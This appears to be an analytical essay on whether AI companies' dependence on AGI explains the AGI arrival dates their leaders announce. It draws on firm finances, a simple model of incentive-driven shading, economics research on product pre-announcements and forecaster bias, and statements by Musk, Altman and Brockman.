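# Does a firm's market position predict the AGI date it announces?

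## The claim and the firms compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and their leaders often publicly predict when it will arrive, but their predictions differ widely. Challengers such as Elon Musk's xAI have tended to predict near dates, while Microsoft and Amazon, which rent computing to other businesses, have mostly avoided giving dates. Investors and governments plan around these announcements, so it matters why the predictions differ.

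One claim is that firms that depend financially on AGI arriving soon announce early dates, while firms that profit either way stay vague. A company whose only business is advanced AI has to keep persuading investors that large returns are near. A company with a profitable cloud or advertising business can wait, so it has little to gain from predicting an early date and would be embarrassed if it were wrong. The claim doesn't specify why the pattern exists. Leaders might bias their forecasts toward what helps the firm, or people who already expect AGI soon might be the ones who found and fund firms that depend on it.

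The claim has two parts, either of which could be false on its own. The first is that, among firms that give dates, those that depend most on AGI give the nearest ones. The second is that firms that depend less on AGI give dates less often. A firm's silence shouldn't be counted as a late date, because an executive who says nothing may privately expect AGI next year.

### Definitions

Firms define AGI differently. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026) quoted this definition alongside the launch of the company's GPT-6 Astra model in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Because the definition tests only paid work, a system could meet it while lacking abilities that children have.

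Superintelligence means AI that clearly exceeds the best humans or, for some speakers, all of humanity together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, now treat it as a matter of degree, so in their usage it has no single arrival date. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far models may surpass people, and that they propose to track progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. In its accounts, SpaceX, which owns xAI, calls its whole AI segment "Super Intelligence", including computing leases.

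Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI," meaning AI that is better than leading experts in most fields and able to work on its own. Most workers are not leading experts, so this standard is higher than the one in OpenAI's charter. Even if executives at the two firms expected the same progress, Anthropic's could therefore announce a later year.

A timeline statement is any public claim about when a named level of AI will arrive, with or without a date or a probability. It can also place the arrival in the present or the past, and two such statements show how much the date depends on the definition of AGI. On September 3, 2026, Brockman closed a press briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Blaise Agüera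 y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts the arrival years earlier. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser (2026, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*). He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, reasoning that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

The two dates are at least three years apart because they rest on different definitions of AGI, not on different facts about any model. Agüera y Arcas's test is whether a system is general, meaning that people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. Brockman's company's test is whether it outperforms people at most paid work. Musser treats generality and performance as independent, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.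 Stricter definitions put the date in the future. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, doesn't call present systems AGI because they need vastly more text and computing power than a person does.

The later date comes from OpenAI and the earlier one from a Google executive, although someone reading the claim carelessly would expect the later date to come from the cloud company. Readers who compared the two years without their definitions would mistake a disagreement about what a word means for evidence about incentives.

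Speakers can also loosen a definition. At the same briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft) and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term. That may be too harsh, since Brockman did state a belief. But declaring AGI has few consequences for a firm when no contract depends on it, so listeners should give the declaration less weight.

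### Dependence and rank

"Market position" can mean a firm's dependence (the extent to which its income and financing rest on advanced AI) or its rank (how its models compare with those of rivals). If dependence drives the dates, OpenAI and Anthropic should announce similar dates that differ from Microsoft's. If rank does, a leading firm should announce different dates from one that is trying to catch up, whatever their sources of income.

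The comparison uses three kinds of firm. A challenger is built around frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and started without a large, profitable business in another field. A hyperscaler runs very large data centers; the hyperscalers compared here are Microsoft, Amazon and Google. An open-weights firm publishes the trained parameters, or weights, of its main models so that others can run them. The table classifies each firm as of December 2026. The entries on capital are coarse judgments. Several firms marked "no" in the last column publish the weights of models other than their main ones.

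| Firm | Main source of income | Need for outside capital | Model standing | Main models' weights open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid use of Claude, mostly by businesses | High: raised $65 billion in May and $81.3 billion in November | First | No |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscriptions and business customers | High: seeking at least $30 billion in September | Second | No |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | For SpaceX: computing leases and other AI revenue, then Starlink internet service | High: SpaceX raised $75 billion in June | Outside the top six in October | No |
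| Google | Advertising and cloud | Moderate: large profits, but plans to raise $80 billion | Third | No |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud | Low | Outside the top six in October | No |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud | Low | Outside the top six in October | No (Nova models) |
| Meta | Advertising | Low | Outside the top six in October | In part (Llama models) |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | Paid access to models | Mixed: investors fund Moonshot and Z.ai; a hedge fund set up and financed DeepSeek | At least 12 points behind the leader in October | Yes |

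The standings come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines many benchmarks into one index. In late October Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with the best model at 58 points and Google's next at 50. The strongest model from an open-weights firm, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, though Moonshot had yet to release its weights. The gap between open and closed models was 3 points before the index switched to harder and more private tests and 12 afterward, so part of the increase may come from the new tests. New releases had changed the order at the top by mid-November, when Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Because a firm's rank can change within weeks, though its dependence rarely does, a fair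 test has to use its rank on the day its leader spoke.

Anthropic and OpenAI depend most plainly on AI because they have no other line of business. Anthropic's quarterly revenue reached $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about 47% from the previous quarter, according to Sacra's investor-research profile, *Anthropic*. Businesses account for 80% of its revenue, and more than 1,000 customers each pay over $1 million a year, according to PitchBook (2026). Those customers are paying for what Claude can do now, but they could cut back. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies growing uneasy about their AI bills as Anthropic prepared its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange. OpenAI postponed its own offering and sought at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion,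 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026).

xAI is harder to place, because its finances now sit inside those of a rocket and satellite company. SpaceX took in $14.6 billion in the third quarter, of which the AI segment brought $7.56 billion and the connectivity business, mostly Starlink, $5.25 billion, by the figures in Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Connectivity earned $2.37 billion in operating income, against $2.79 billion for the whole company. Of the $19.6 billion that SpaceX spent on capital projects in those three months, $16.44 billion went to AI, as EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) records.

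Much of that AI revenue comes from rivals. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of what the AI segment earned. SpaceX therefore gains when a competitor's models sell, as a hyperscaler does, but it also spends on its own models, as a challenger does. The claim gives no clear prediction for such a hybrid, though it applied more clearly to xAI before the merger.

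The hyperscalers also have a stake in AGI. Anthropic's funding round in May included $15 billion that cloud companies had promised earlier, Business Today (2026) reports. Amazon then raised the book value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in a single quarter, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a vendor's page that quotes Amazon's quarterly filing. With that much money tied to a challenger's share price, Amazon has a reason to want investors excited about AGI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* counts Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its data centers as a threat to Anthropic's lead. "Profits either way" is thus a matter of degree, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google fit the description only in the sense that each would remain very large and profitable if AGI took another twenty years.

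Google is the most informative case in the table because it combines a high rank with low dependence. If its leaders give AGI dates similar to those from OpenAI's leaders, then closeness to the frontier, and perhaps what people there can see, matters more than the source of income. If their dates are closer to those from Microsoft's leaders, dependence looks like the better predictor. Comparing xAI in its years as a private start-up with Anthropic is also useful, because both relied on investors' money while their models ranked differently.

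### Challengers in the lead

These firms are no longer challengers in the ordinary sense of being behind. On May 28, 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, which put it above OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic Surpasses OpenAI with $965 Billion Valuation* (2026) adds that Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February. Because the market was rising fast between March and May, the gap doesn't show exactly how much more investors valued Anthropic than OpenAI. Later events also suggest that Anthropic is no longer behind. Its shares began trading on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record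 IPO* (2026). Anthropic also has the top-ranked model. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which listed in June.

The word therefore refers to how a firm began and where its money comes from, not to whether it is winning. In a popular version of the claim, firms that are behind talk up AGI to get attention. That version cannot explain any early dates Anthropic and OpenAI announce now, because they lead the rankings, but dependence still could. A stock market listing also changes the legal risk a chief executive takes by speaking, since shareholders can sue over misleading statements.

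### What to record, and what would refute the claim

Six features of a timeline statement lend themselves to comparison:

- whether the speaker names a date at all;
- how near that date is, counted in years from the day of the statement;
- which level of AI the speaker means, in the speaker's own definition;
- what probability the speaker attaches, if any;
- who is speaking, and whether for the firm or personally;
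- the occasion, such as a product launch, a funding round, an interview or a filing.

Brockman gave a date zero years away. His definition of AGI was loose, with the charter as background. He attached no probability, and said only that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He was expressing a personal belief at the launch of a product that OpenAI wanted to sell. An entry reading "OpenAI: 2026" would omit nearly all of this.

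The speaker needs a separate entry because a handful of individuals make most of the statements, and their temperaments differ. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarizes portraits from a book by the journalist Kevin Roose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likens himself to the physicist Leo Szilard, who pressed for the atomic bomb and then tried to restrain its use. Altman is described as a gifted salesman with unshakable faith in ever larger models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a scientist who long doubted that approach. These are one journalist's readings, reported second-hand. Still, a reader could use each portrait to predict something about how the man talks about AGI without looking at his firm's accounts. With only one leader per firm, it is hard to separate the influence of the leader's temperament from that of the firm's market position.

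Several results would count against the claim. The most direct would be that hyperscalers name AGI dates as often as challengers do, and dates just as near, under comparable definitions. Another would be that the gap between the groups disappears once each statement is matched to what its speaker meant by AGI. Changes over time offer a sharper test because they hold the firm or the person fixed. If a company's dependence rises or falls but its dates stay the same, or if a leader keeps the same forecast after moving to a different kind of firm, market position explains little of the forecast. If dates shift at every firm at once after a technical advance, that would suggest the speakers are responding to evidence.

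Jensen Huang is an apparent counterexample. He runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips to competing laboratories and so earns money whichever of them wins. Yet he made a specific claim after the launch of Astra, saying that "AGI has arrived", as Open Magazine's *Jensen Huang says 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports. However, Nvidia's sales depend on how much the laboratories spend, and they spend more when they and their investors believe AGI is close. Huang therefore counts against the claim only if "either way" means whichever firm wins. The argument about incentives requires it to mean whether AGI comes soon or late, and in that sense his statement fits the claim, because Nvidia belongs with the firms that need AGI soon.

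## Why market position might change an announced date

A chief executive who names a date for AGI usually faces no immediate penalty for doing so. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no penalty when it proves false. Cheap talk can still inform people when both sides want the same outcome, as when a driver signals which lane she is about to take. Listeners learn nothing from it when the speaker wants them to believe it whether or not it is true. An investor who hears that AGI is three years away should therefore ask whether the firm would have said so even if it believed otherwise.

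A costly signal is an act or statement that would carry a large expected loss for someone who did not believe what it implies. An example would be borrowing heavily for data centers that pay off only if AGI comes soon. Most announced dates fall between a costly signal and a statement with no consequences, because a leader who turns out to be badly wrong loses some credibility. How much a leader can benefit from exaggerating depends on the size of that loss compared with the gain from sounding optimistic.

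### A simple model of shading

Suppose a firm privately expects AGI in T years and announces that it will arrive in a years. The firm shades its date by T − a years. Let g be what it gains from each year of earliness, in funding, recruits or customers, and let c be the cost of being wrong. Its payoff is

g(T − a) − (c/2)(T − a)²

The firm's gain rises in proportion to the shading, T − a, while the penalty rises with its square, so listeners punish large errors much more than small ones. A small increase in shading adds to the gain at a rate of g per year of shading and to the penalty at a rate of c(T − a). The firm does best where the two rates are equal, which means announcing a date g/c years too early.

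A challenger with g = 2 and c = 1, in any unit of value, does best by shading its date by two years. That yields 4 − 2 = 2, while one year yields 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and three years yields 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. A hyperscaler with g = 0.5 and c = 2 has less to gain and more to lose, so it does best by shading by three months. Shading by a full year would leave it worse off than honesty. If c were zero, as in pure cheap talk, either firm could announce that AGI will arrive tomorrow without penalty, so nobody would have a reason to believe the announcement.

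In this version the hyperscaler still names a date, but uncertainty can explain why it might say nothing. Suppose T is only a best guess, and the firm's honest forecasts typically miss by about σ years (the standard deviation of their error). Even announcing T itself then carries an expected penalty of cσ²/2, and the firm gains by naming a date only if g/c is larger than σ. With σ at one year, the challenger still comes out 1.5 ahead, but the hyperscaler would lose about 0.94 by naming a date, so it doesn't. The same formula thus produces both parts of the claim, that dependent firms announce earlier dates and that other firms announce fewer. But if σ were three years, which is modest for AGI, neither firm would name a date, and a firm with nothing to gain from earliness would never name one. Real leaders must have other reasons to name dates, such as attention, a wish to warn people, or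 pressure from interviewers.

Two firms that do speak can announce the same date for different reasons. One expects AGI in five years, has g = 2 and c = 1, and subtracts two years from its date. The other expects AGI in three years, gains nothing from announcing an earlier date, and reports what it believes. Both announce three years. Listeners can't tell from these identical statements which firm is shading its date. They could add the missing years back if they knew g and c for each firm, but they can't see either value. To find the motive, they have to look at whether the date moves when the firm's need for money changes, what the firm does with its own money, and how its earlier dates turned out.

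A vague definition of AGI lowers the penalty for a wrong date because it makes the error hard to prove. If c falls from 1 to 0.5, the challenger's best shading doubles to four years. A distant date also lowers the penalty, since an executive who names 2045 may have retired by then. A stock market listing raises it by adding legal risk.

### Lessons from early product announcements

Computer makers faced a similar choice long before AI companies did. IBM announced its System/360 computers in the 1960s far ahead of delivery, and the US Department of Justice accused it of doing so to hurt competitors. The industry's word for products that arrive very late or never is vaporware.

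An early announcement can hurt a competitor even if it is true. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) studies goods that become more useful as more people use compatible ones. Customers who hear that a better but incompatible system is coming may decide to wait for it. If they do, the old system gains fewer users and the new one starts with more, so the timing of the announcement can decide whether the new system replaces the old one. This may hurt people who already own the old system and later buyers who would have preferred it.

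Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005) report in *Vaporware* that Dranove and Gandal found that the announcement of DIVX, a rival video disc format, slowed the adoption of the DVD. An AI firm could gain in the same way if its timeline persuaded businesses not to commit to a competitor's models. But the effect depends on customers being stuck with what they buy, and a business that can switch model suppliers in a week has no reason to wait. Customers would also have to take a forecast such as "AGI will arrive in 2028" to mean that the firm making it will get there first.

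Farrell and Saloner assumed that announcements are truthful. Economists who defended IBM argued that firms have to be truthful, since getting caught in a lie would ruin their reputations. Choi and colleagues worked out when that argument holds. In their model, a firm learns privately whether its next product will be strong or weak and then describes it to customers, who either buy an existing product now or wait. The firm always wants them to wait. If the firm launches only one product, it will call even a weak one strong, so customers ignore its description. If it will launch a second product later, customers who catch it lying about the first will be less willing to wait for the second.

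That threat matters more to some firms than to others. Suppose one developer has an 80% chance of making a strong product each time, a less capable one has a 20% chance, and customers cannot tell which is which. Both would gain equally by overselling a weak first product. The more capable firm has more to lose, because its second product will probably be strong, and a strong product earns more from each customer who waits for it. Under the right conditions, the more capable firm admits that its first product is weak and the other oversells. Customers who understand this treat an admission as a sign of ability. They put the chance of a strong second product at 80% after an admission and at 20% after they discover that a firm has oversold its first.

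Levy's earlier essay, also titled *Vaporware*, reached a similar result for release dates, which are closer to AGI timelines. In his model, customers do not know when an upgrade will be ready. Firms that will release it relatively early announce the true date, while firms that will release it later announce false dates and take market share from a competitor. Applied to AGI, both models predict that leading laboratories will be fairly honest and trailing ones will exaggerate, whether their money comes from investors or from advertising.

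Other models suggest the opposite. In one by Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001), as Choi and colleagues describe it, a firm falsely announces a product to discourage rivals from developing their own. In *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, an incumbent may likewise announce untruthfully to keep a new competitor out. If so, the leaders would exaggerate most. But the incumbent in frontier AI could be OpenAI or Anthropic as easily as Google, so these models don't imply that hyperscalers in particular would exaggerate. Deterrence also fits AGI poorly. A rival may abandon a product that another firm is about to launch, but a rival that hears AGI is two years away may spend more because the prize seems close.

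All of this assumes that somebody responds to announcements. *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre-announcement signals* tested whether investors do, using an event study, which measures how a share price moves around a piece of news. Investors valued announcements that were relatively hard to reverse because they came with evidence, and ignored the others. If they treat AGI dates the same way, g is close to zero for a date given without evidence, and a firm has little reason to shade. This is a serious problem for the incentive explanation, though it could still hold if the gain comes from people other than public shareholders, such as recruits, journalists, or the few large investors who set the price in a private funding round.

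### Forecasters who gain from publicity

Economic forecasters are a closer comparison than computer makers in one respect, because they announce numbers that everyone can check a year later. In *Rational Bias In Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) asked why so many of them publish forecasts far from their profession's average when the average is nearly always more accurate. Their explanation starts with two kinds of client: regular users, who watch a forecaster's whole record, and occasional users, who go to whoever did best last time. Newspapers encourage people to choose by the latest result, because they celebrate the year's most accurate forecaster and don't name the worst ones.

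A forecaster who wants publicity can gain by avoiding the crowd. Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 20% chance of 2% growth and a 5% chance of 4% growth. If ten forecasters announce 2% and share the publicity when they are right, each can expect 2% of it, while someone who announces 4% alone can expect 5%. If forecasters cared only about publicity, they would spread out until the share of them announcing each growth rate matched its probability. If they cared only about accuracy, with a penalty that grows with the square of the error as in the shading model, they would all announce the mean. A wide spread of forecasts therefore doesn't prove that forecasters disagree, because it can arise even when they all believe the same thing.

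Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth that 129 organizations gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. They sorted the organizations into six groups and predicted that independent forecasters, whose business depends on being noticed, would differ most from the average forecast, and that industrial corporations, which use forecasts for their own planning, would differ least. The independents' forecasts differed from the average by 0.82 percentage points and the corporations' by 0.37. The type of organization accounted for about 10% of the variation in distance from the average. Of the 38 organizations with long enough records, only one was more accurate than the average forecast over the whole period.

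The study is good evidence that a forecaster's employer is related to what the forecaster announces, but it doesn't establish why. Someone with unusual opinions may be more likely to leave a bank and start a consultancy, which would produce the same results without anyone slanting a forecast. The researchers also didn't directly measure whether each employer values publicity, but inferred it from its line of business.

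The paper also provides no evidence that forecasters shade their forecasts in a particular direction. Independent forecasters were more extreme but not more optimistic, and the type of employer explained less than 1% of the variation once high and low forecasts could cancel out. The claim about AGI is that dependent firms announce dates that are too early. The lack of a directional effect isn't strong evidence against it, because the six employer groups did not separate companies that gain a lot from economic growth from those that gain little.

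Ito (1990), whose work Laster and colleagues discuss, found that exchange rate forecasts leaned toward outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's employer, a pattern he called "wishful expectations". Exporters and importers, for instance, have opposite interests in the rate between the dollar and the yen, so the study could compare firms that would gain from a change with firms that would lose. It is the nearest precedent for the claim about AGI. As with that claim, Ito could not tell whether the forecasters were responding to what their employers rewarded or had come to believe what suited them.

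A *Blue Chip* growth forecaster has to be right to win anything, whereas someone who predicts AGI gets the headline on the day of the prediction. Laster and colleagues consider a version of this, which they call the Rolodex hypothesis after the desktop card file. It holds that journalists and managers want to hear the extremes, so they keep calling the same optimist and the same pessimist, whether or not either is right. On this account, a person who always names a near date for AGI and a person who always names a distant one are both in demand, so each has a reason to keep making the same prediction.

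### Do timelines follow funding?

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), a critic of the industry, writes in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that shifting AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles, competitive pressure and the need to stay ahead in the race. The paper uses "deep hype" to mean promises of civilizational change that keep attracting money and attention but are set so far into an undefined future that almost nobody can check them. The paper argues that venture capital drives this hype because venture investors profit from backing things that don't exist yet and encourage founders to overpromise.

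The evidence on timelines is a short list of dated remarks. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI by 2028. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. A month later Amodei named 2026 as the earliest possibility for Anthropic's powerful AI but said it could take much longer. In January 2025 Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and in June Hassabis said that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. The paper separately mentions Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023 and OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025.

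Belsunces Gonçalves never matches the remarks to the investments, and the sentence about funding cycles cites no source. Altman's confident remark in January 2025 did come three months before the April round, but OpenAI raises money so often that its leader will be within months of a round whenever he speaks. The DeepMind remarks fit the claim badly, because two of its founders, Legg and Hassabis, spoke fourteen years apart but named years only two apart. The remarks also refer to different levels of AI, so the date can appear to change when the speakers are predicting different things. The paper describes itself as theoretical, and its claim about funding is best read as a hypothesis. Testing it would require collecting all of a firm's dated statements, including those from months when it was not raising money, holding the definition fixed, and checking whether the dates moved nearer before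 each round and further away afterward.

The paper's argument about vagueness is more useful because it conflicts with the shading model, in which a firm gains by naming a definite early date. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks an open horizon serves promoters better, since it creates urgency without a deadline that could disappoint anyone. "A few thousand days" from September 2024 could mean 2030 or 2038. If this is right, the firms that depend most on AGI should prefer vague phrases to calendar years, and hyperscalers would not be the only ones to be vague. The paper includes little discussion of whether the speakers meant what they said, because it treats AGI as technically infeasible from the start.

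### Explanations that do not need shading

Dependent firms could announce the earliest dates even if their speakers believe those dates. People who expect AGI in five years have a much stronger reason to start an AGI company than people who expect it in thirty, and the investors who back them are likely to share their view. In this selection explanation, beliefs about AGI shape a firm's market position, whereas in the incentive explanation, market position shapes the date a firm announces.

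Selection can also bias founders' dates even when the founders are sincere. If AGI is really ten years away and five engineers estimate 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15 years, their average is exactly right. But if only the two who expect it soonest start companies, the founders' average is 6.5 years, which is 3.5 years too early, even though both gave sincere estimates. A record of missed early dates therefore can't show by itself that founders exaggerate. Estimates they gave before they had companies to finance are better evidence, because those should already be early if selection is the cause, but not necessarily if incentives are.

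Inside information would also make the leading laboratories' dates differ from other people's. Their staff see unreleased models and the results of large training runs months before the public does. If this information drives their dates, Google's should be similar to OpenAI's. Laboratory leaders should also forecast better than well-informed outsiders, and their dates should move shortly before a big result becomes public. Belief in rapid progress alone would not give them this advantage.

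The simplest alternative explanation is personal habit. Some leaders are optimistic about every schedule they set. A leader like that will also announce near dates for products unrelated to AI, miss them by similar proportions, and do the same at each company he runs. But if optimism made him famous, it can be hard to tell whether he sets near dates out of habit or because he has been rewarded for them.

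Incumbents may have reasons to announce later dates than they expect, which means g is negative. With g = −1 and c = 1, a firm that expects AGI in five years announces six. Its customers may not want to hear that the software they are buying, or their staff, will soon be obsolete. In the model by Choi and colleagues, the seller of today's product loses customers who wait for something better, and a hyperscaler sells many of today's products. Contracts can also matter, because a partner whose rights end when AGI arrives has an interest in a late date or a demanding definition.

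Concern about regulation could make a firm's announced date later or earlier. A firm that fears new rules may call AGI distant so that legislators feel no urgency. But Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promoters call it imminent for the same purpose, to persuade governments that there is only time to invest. A leader who wants stricter rules also has a reason to name a near date. To explain a date by a firm's attitude to regulation, we therefore first need to know what the firm wants from regulators.

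The table lists the implications that distinguish each explanation from the others. It leaves out differing definitions of AGI. If those explain the gap, it would disappear once everyone used the same definition.

| Explanation | A leader moves to a less dependent firm | A firm comes to need much more money | How the dates turn out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | The date moves later, or the leader stops giving one | The date moves nearer | Too early, most of all at dependent firms |
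| Selection | The date stays the same | No change while the same people are in charge | Often too early |
| Inside information | The date changes only if the leader sees different research | No change | More accurate than outsiders' dates |
| Personal habit | The date stays the same | No change | Wrong in the speaker's usual direction |
| Reasons to lengthen | The date moves later if the new firm has customers or partners to reassure | The date moves nearer if investors now matter more than those customers | Too late |

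These explanations can also combine. An engineer who sincerely expects AGI in three years may found a company, raise billions on that forecast, and later see evidence that AGI will take six. Selection explains the first date. If he sees the new evidence and still says three years, incentives or habit explain why, and the only visible sign is that his announced date hasn't changed.

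## Dates announced by xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei make most of the timeline statements from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three expect very capable AI soon, but they rarely forecast the same thing. Musk has given dates for several levels of AI, Altman now talks less about AGI than about automated researchers, and Amodei forecasts "powerful AI".

### Musk's thresholds

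In April 2024, when xAI was a private start-up, Musk made two forecasts in a single answer. He guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person "probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025, and that AI as a whole would probably exceed all humans in five years, meaning 2029. Marcus (2026) quotes the full answer, including Musk's reasoning, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Musk thought the hardware dedicated to AI was growing tenfold at least every nine months. Over five years, that would multiply it more than four million times. But deriving a date from hardware growth also requires an estimate of how much computing matches a human mind, and Musk gave none.

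Musk has since moved his date for AI exceeding all of humanity to about 2031. In July 2026 he told The Economist that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about and around five years". Ingham (2026) reports in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* that the interview came a month after SpaceX's stock market listing made him the world's first trillionaire.

On August 31 Musk posted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms)" at a superhuman level. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI forecasts, calls this the 2024 prediction with the date pushed back from 2025 to 2027, but the two predictions differ slightly. Beating people at every digital task is harder than being smarter than any one person, because the best programmer and the best translator are different people. However,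 the new prediction leaves out physical work. Musk may have changed the date, the threshold or both.

Musk has tied AGI to a model instead of a year. On September 14 someone on X asked him how close Grok 4.8, then in training at xAI, was to AGI, and he replied that Grok 5 would be AGI. In the same round of replies he put Grok 4.7 level with Anthropic's Opus 5.0 and said that Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). He didn't define AGI further or give a release date, so nobody can show the forecast to be wrong until Grok 5 exists. The forecast works much like computer makers' early product announcements, since it gives customers who believe it a reason to wait for xAI's later models.

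On November 22, Musk posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (reproduced in Mark, *Elon Musk*, 2026). He did not name a system or a test in the post. Ten weeks earlier, he had said that AGI, usually considered the lower threshold, would come with a future model. It is also unclear what he means by "super intelligence", because SpaceX uses "Super Intelligence" for its whole AI business.

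In August, Musk told SpaceX employees that within five years AI would "for sure" be 99% of the company's value, which would be "some astronomical number" (Terzo, 2026, *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Employees 'AI Will be 99% The Value'*). He had just given The Economist the same five years for AI to exceed humanity. Later that month he told the staff of Cursor, which SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first (Landymore, 2026, *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*). Landymore finds this argument senseless, but it shows a motive for urgency other than the share price.

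### Altman and OpenAI's research goals

Altman began to play down AGI before he announced that OpenAI could build it. At a New York Times event in December 2024, he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", Alex Heath reported for The Verge. Altman expected a long period between AGI and superintelligence, with most of the safety concerns arising in the later part.

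A month later Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", meaning as defined in OpenAI's charter. He gave no date there, but around the same time he suggested in a Bloomberg interview that AGI might arrive during the current presidential term, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki, which summarizes TIME's account. The term ends in January 2029.

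By June 2025, Altman had moved on to superintelligence. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected systems that could figure out novel insights to arrive in 2026 and said that robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027.

Altman's best-known date, 2030, comes from an interview with the German newspaper Die Welt in September 2025. The forecast is easy to misdate because Fortune republished its article about the interview, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, on June 21, 2026. A note at the end of the article gives the original date, September 26, 2025. A reader who missed the note would place the forecast nine months too late and could wrongly conclude that Altman hadn't changed his tone by the summer of 2026.

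The headline also changes the forecast. Altman said he would be "very surprised" if there were no extraordinarily capable models by 2030 that could do things people can't do themselves. He was giving a latest date, so he presumably expects such models earlier. In the same interview, he thought it would become very plausible "in another couple of years" for AI to make scientific discoveries that humans can't make alone. He said this would start to feel like superintelligence to him, which suggests a date of about 2027.

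OpenAI's most checkable dates concern its own research. In a livestream on October 28, 2025, Altman set goals of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The researcher would handle whole research projects on its own (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, restated the later goal in softer terms in June, in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). Their "internal belief" was that by March 2028 AI systems "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff.

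On September 6, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the intern goal and was making "strong progress" toward an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the intern as a system that people can give clearly specified research jobs, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The automated researcher would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

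These goals include a month and a rough description of the system, which Musk's dates often lack. But OpenAI wrote the definitions and did the measuring. A goal also differs from a forecast, since a manager may try to speed up work by setting a deadline she expects to miss. And an automated AI researcher needn't be AGI, because it could be excellent at machine learning but poor at most other jobs.

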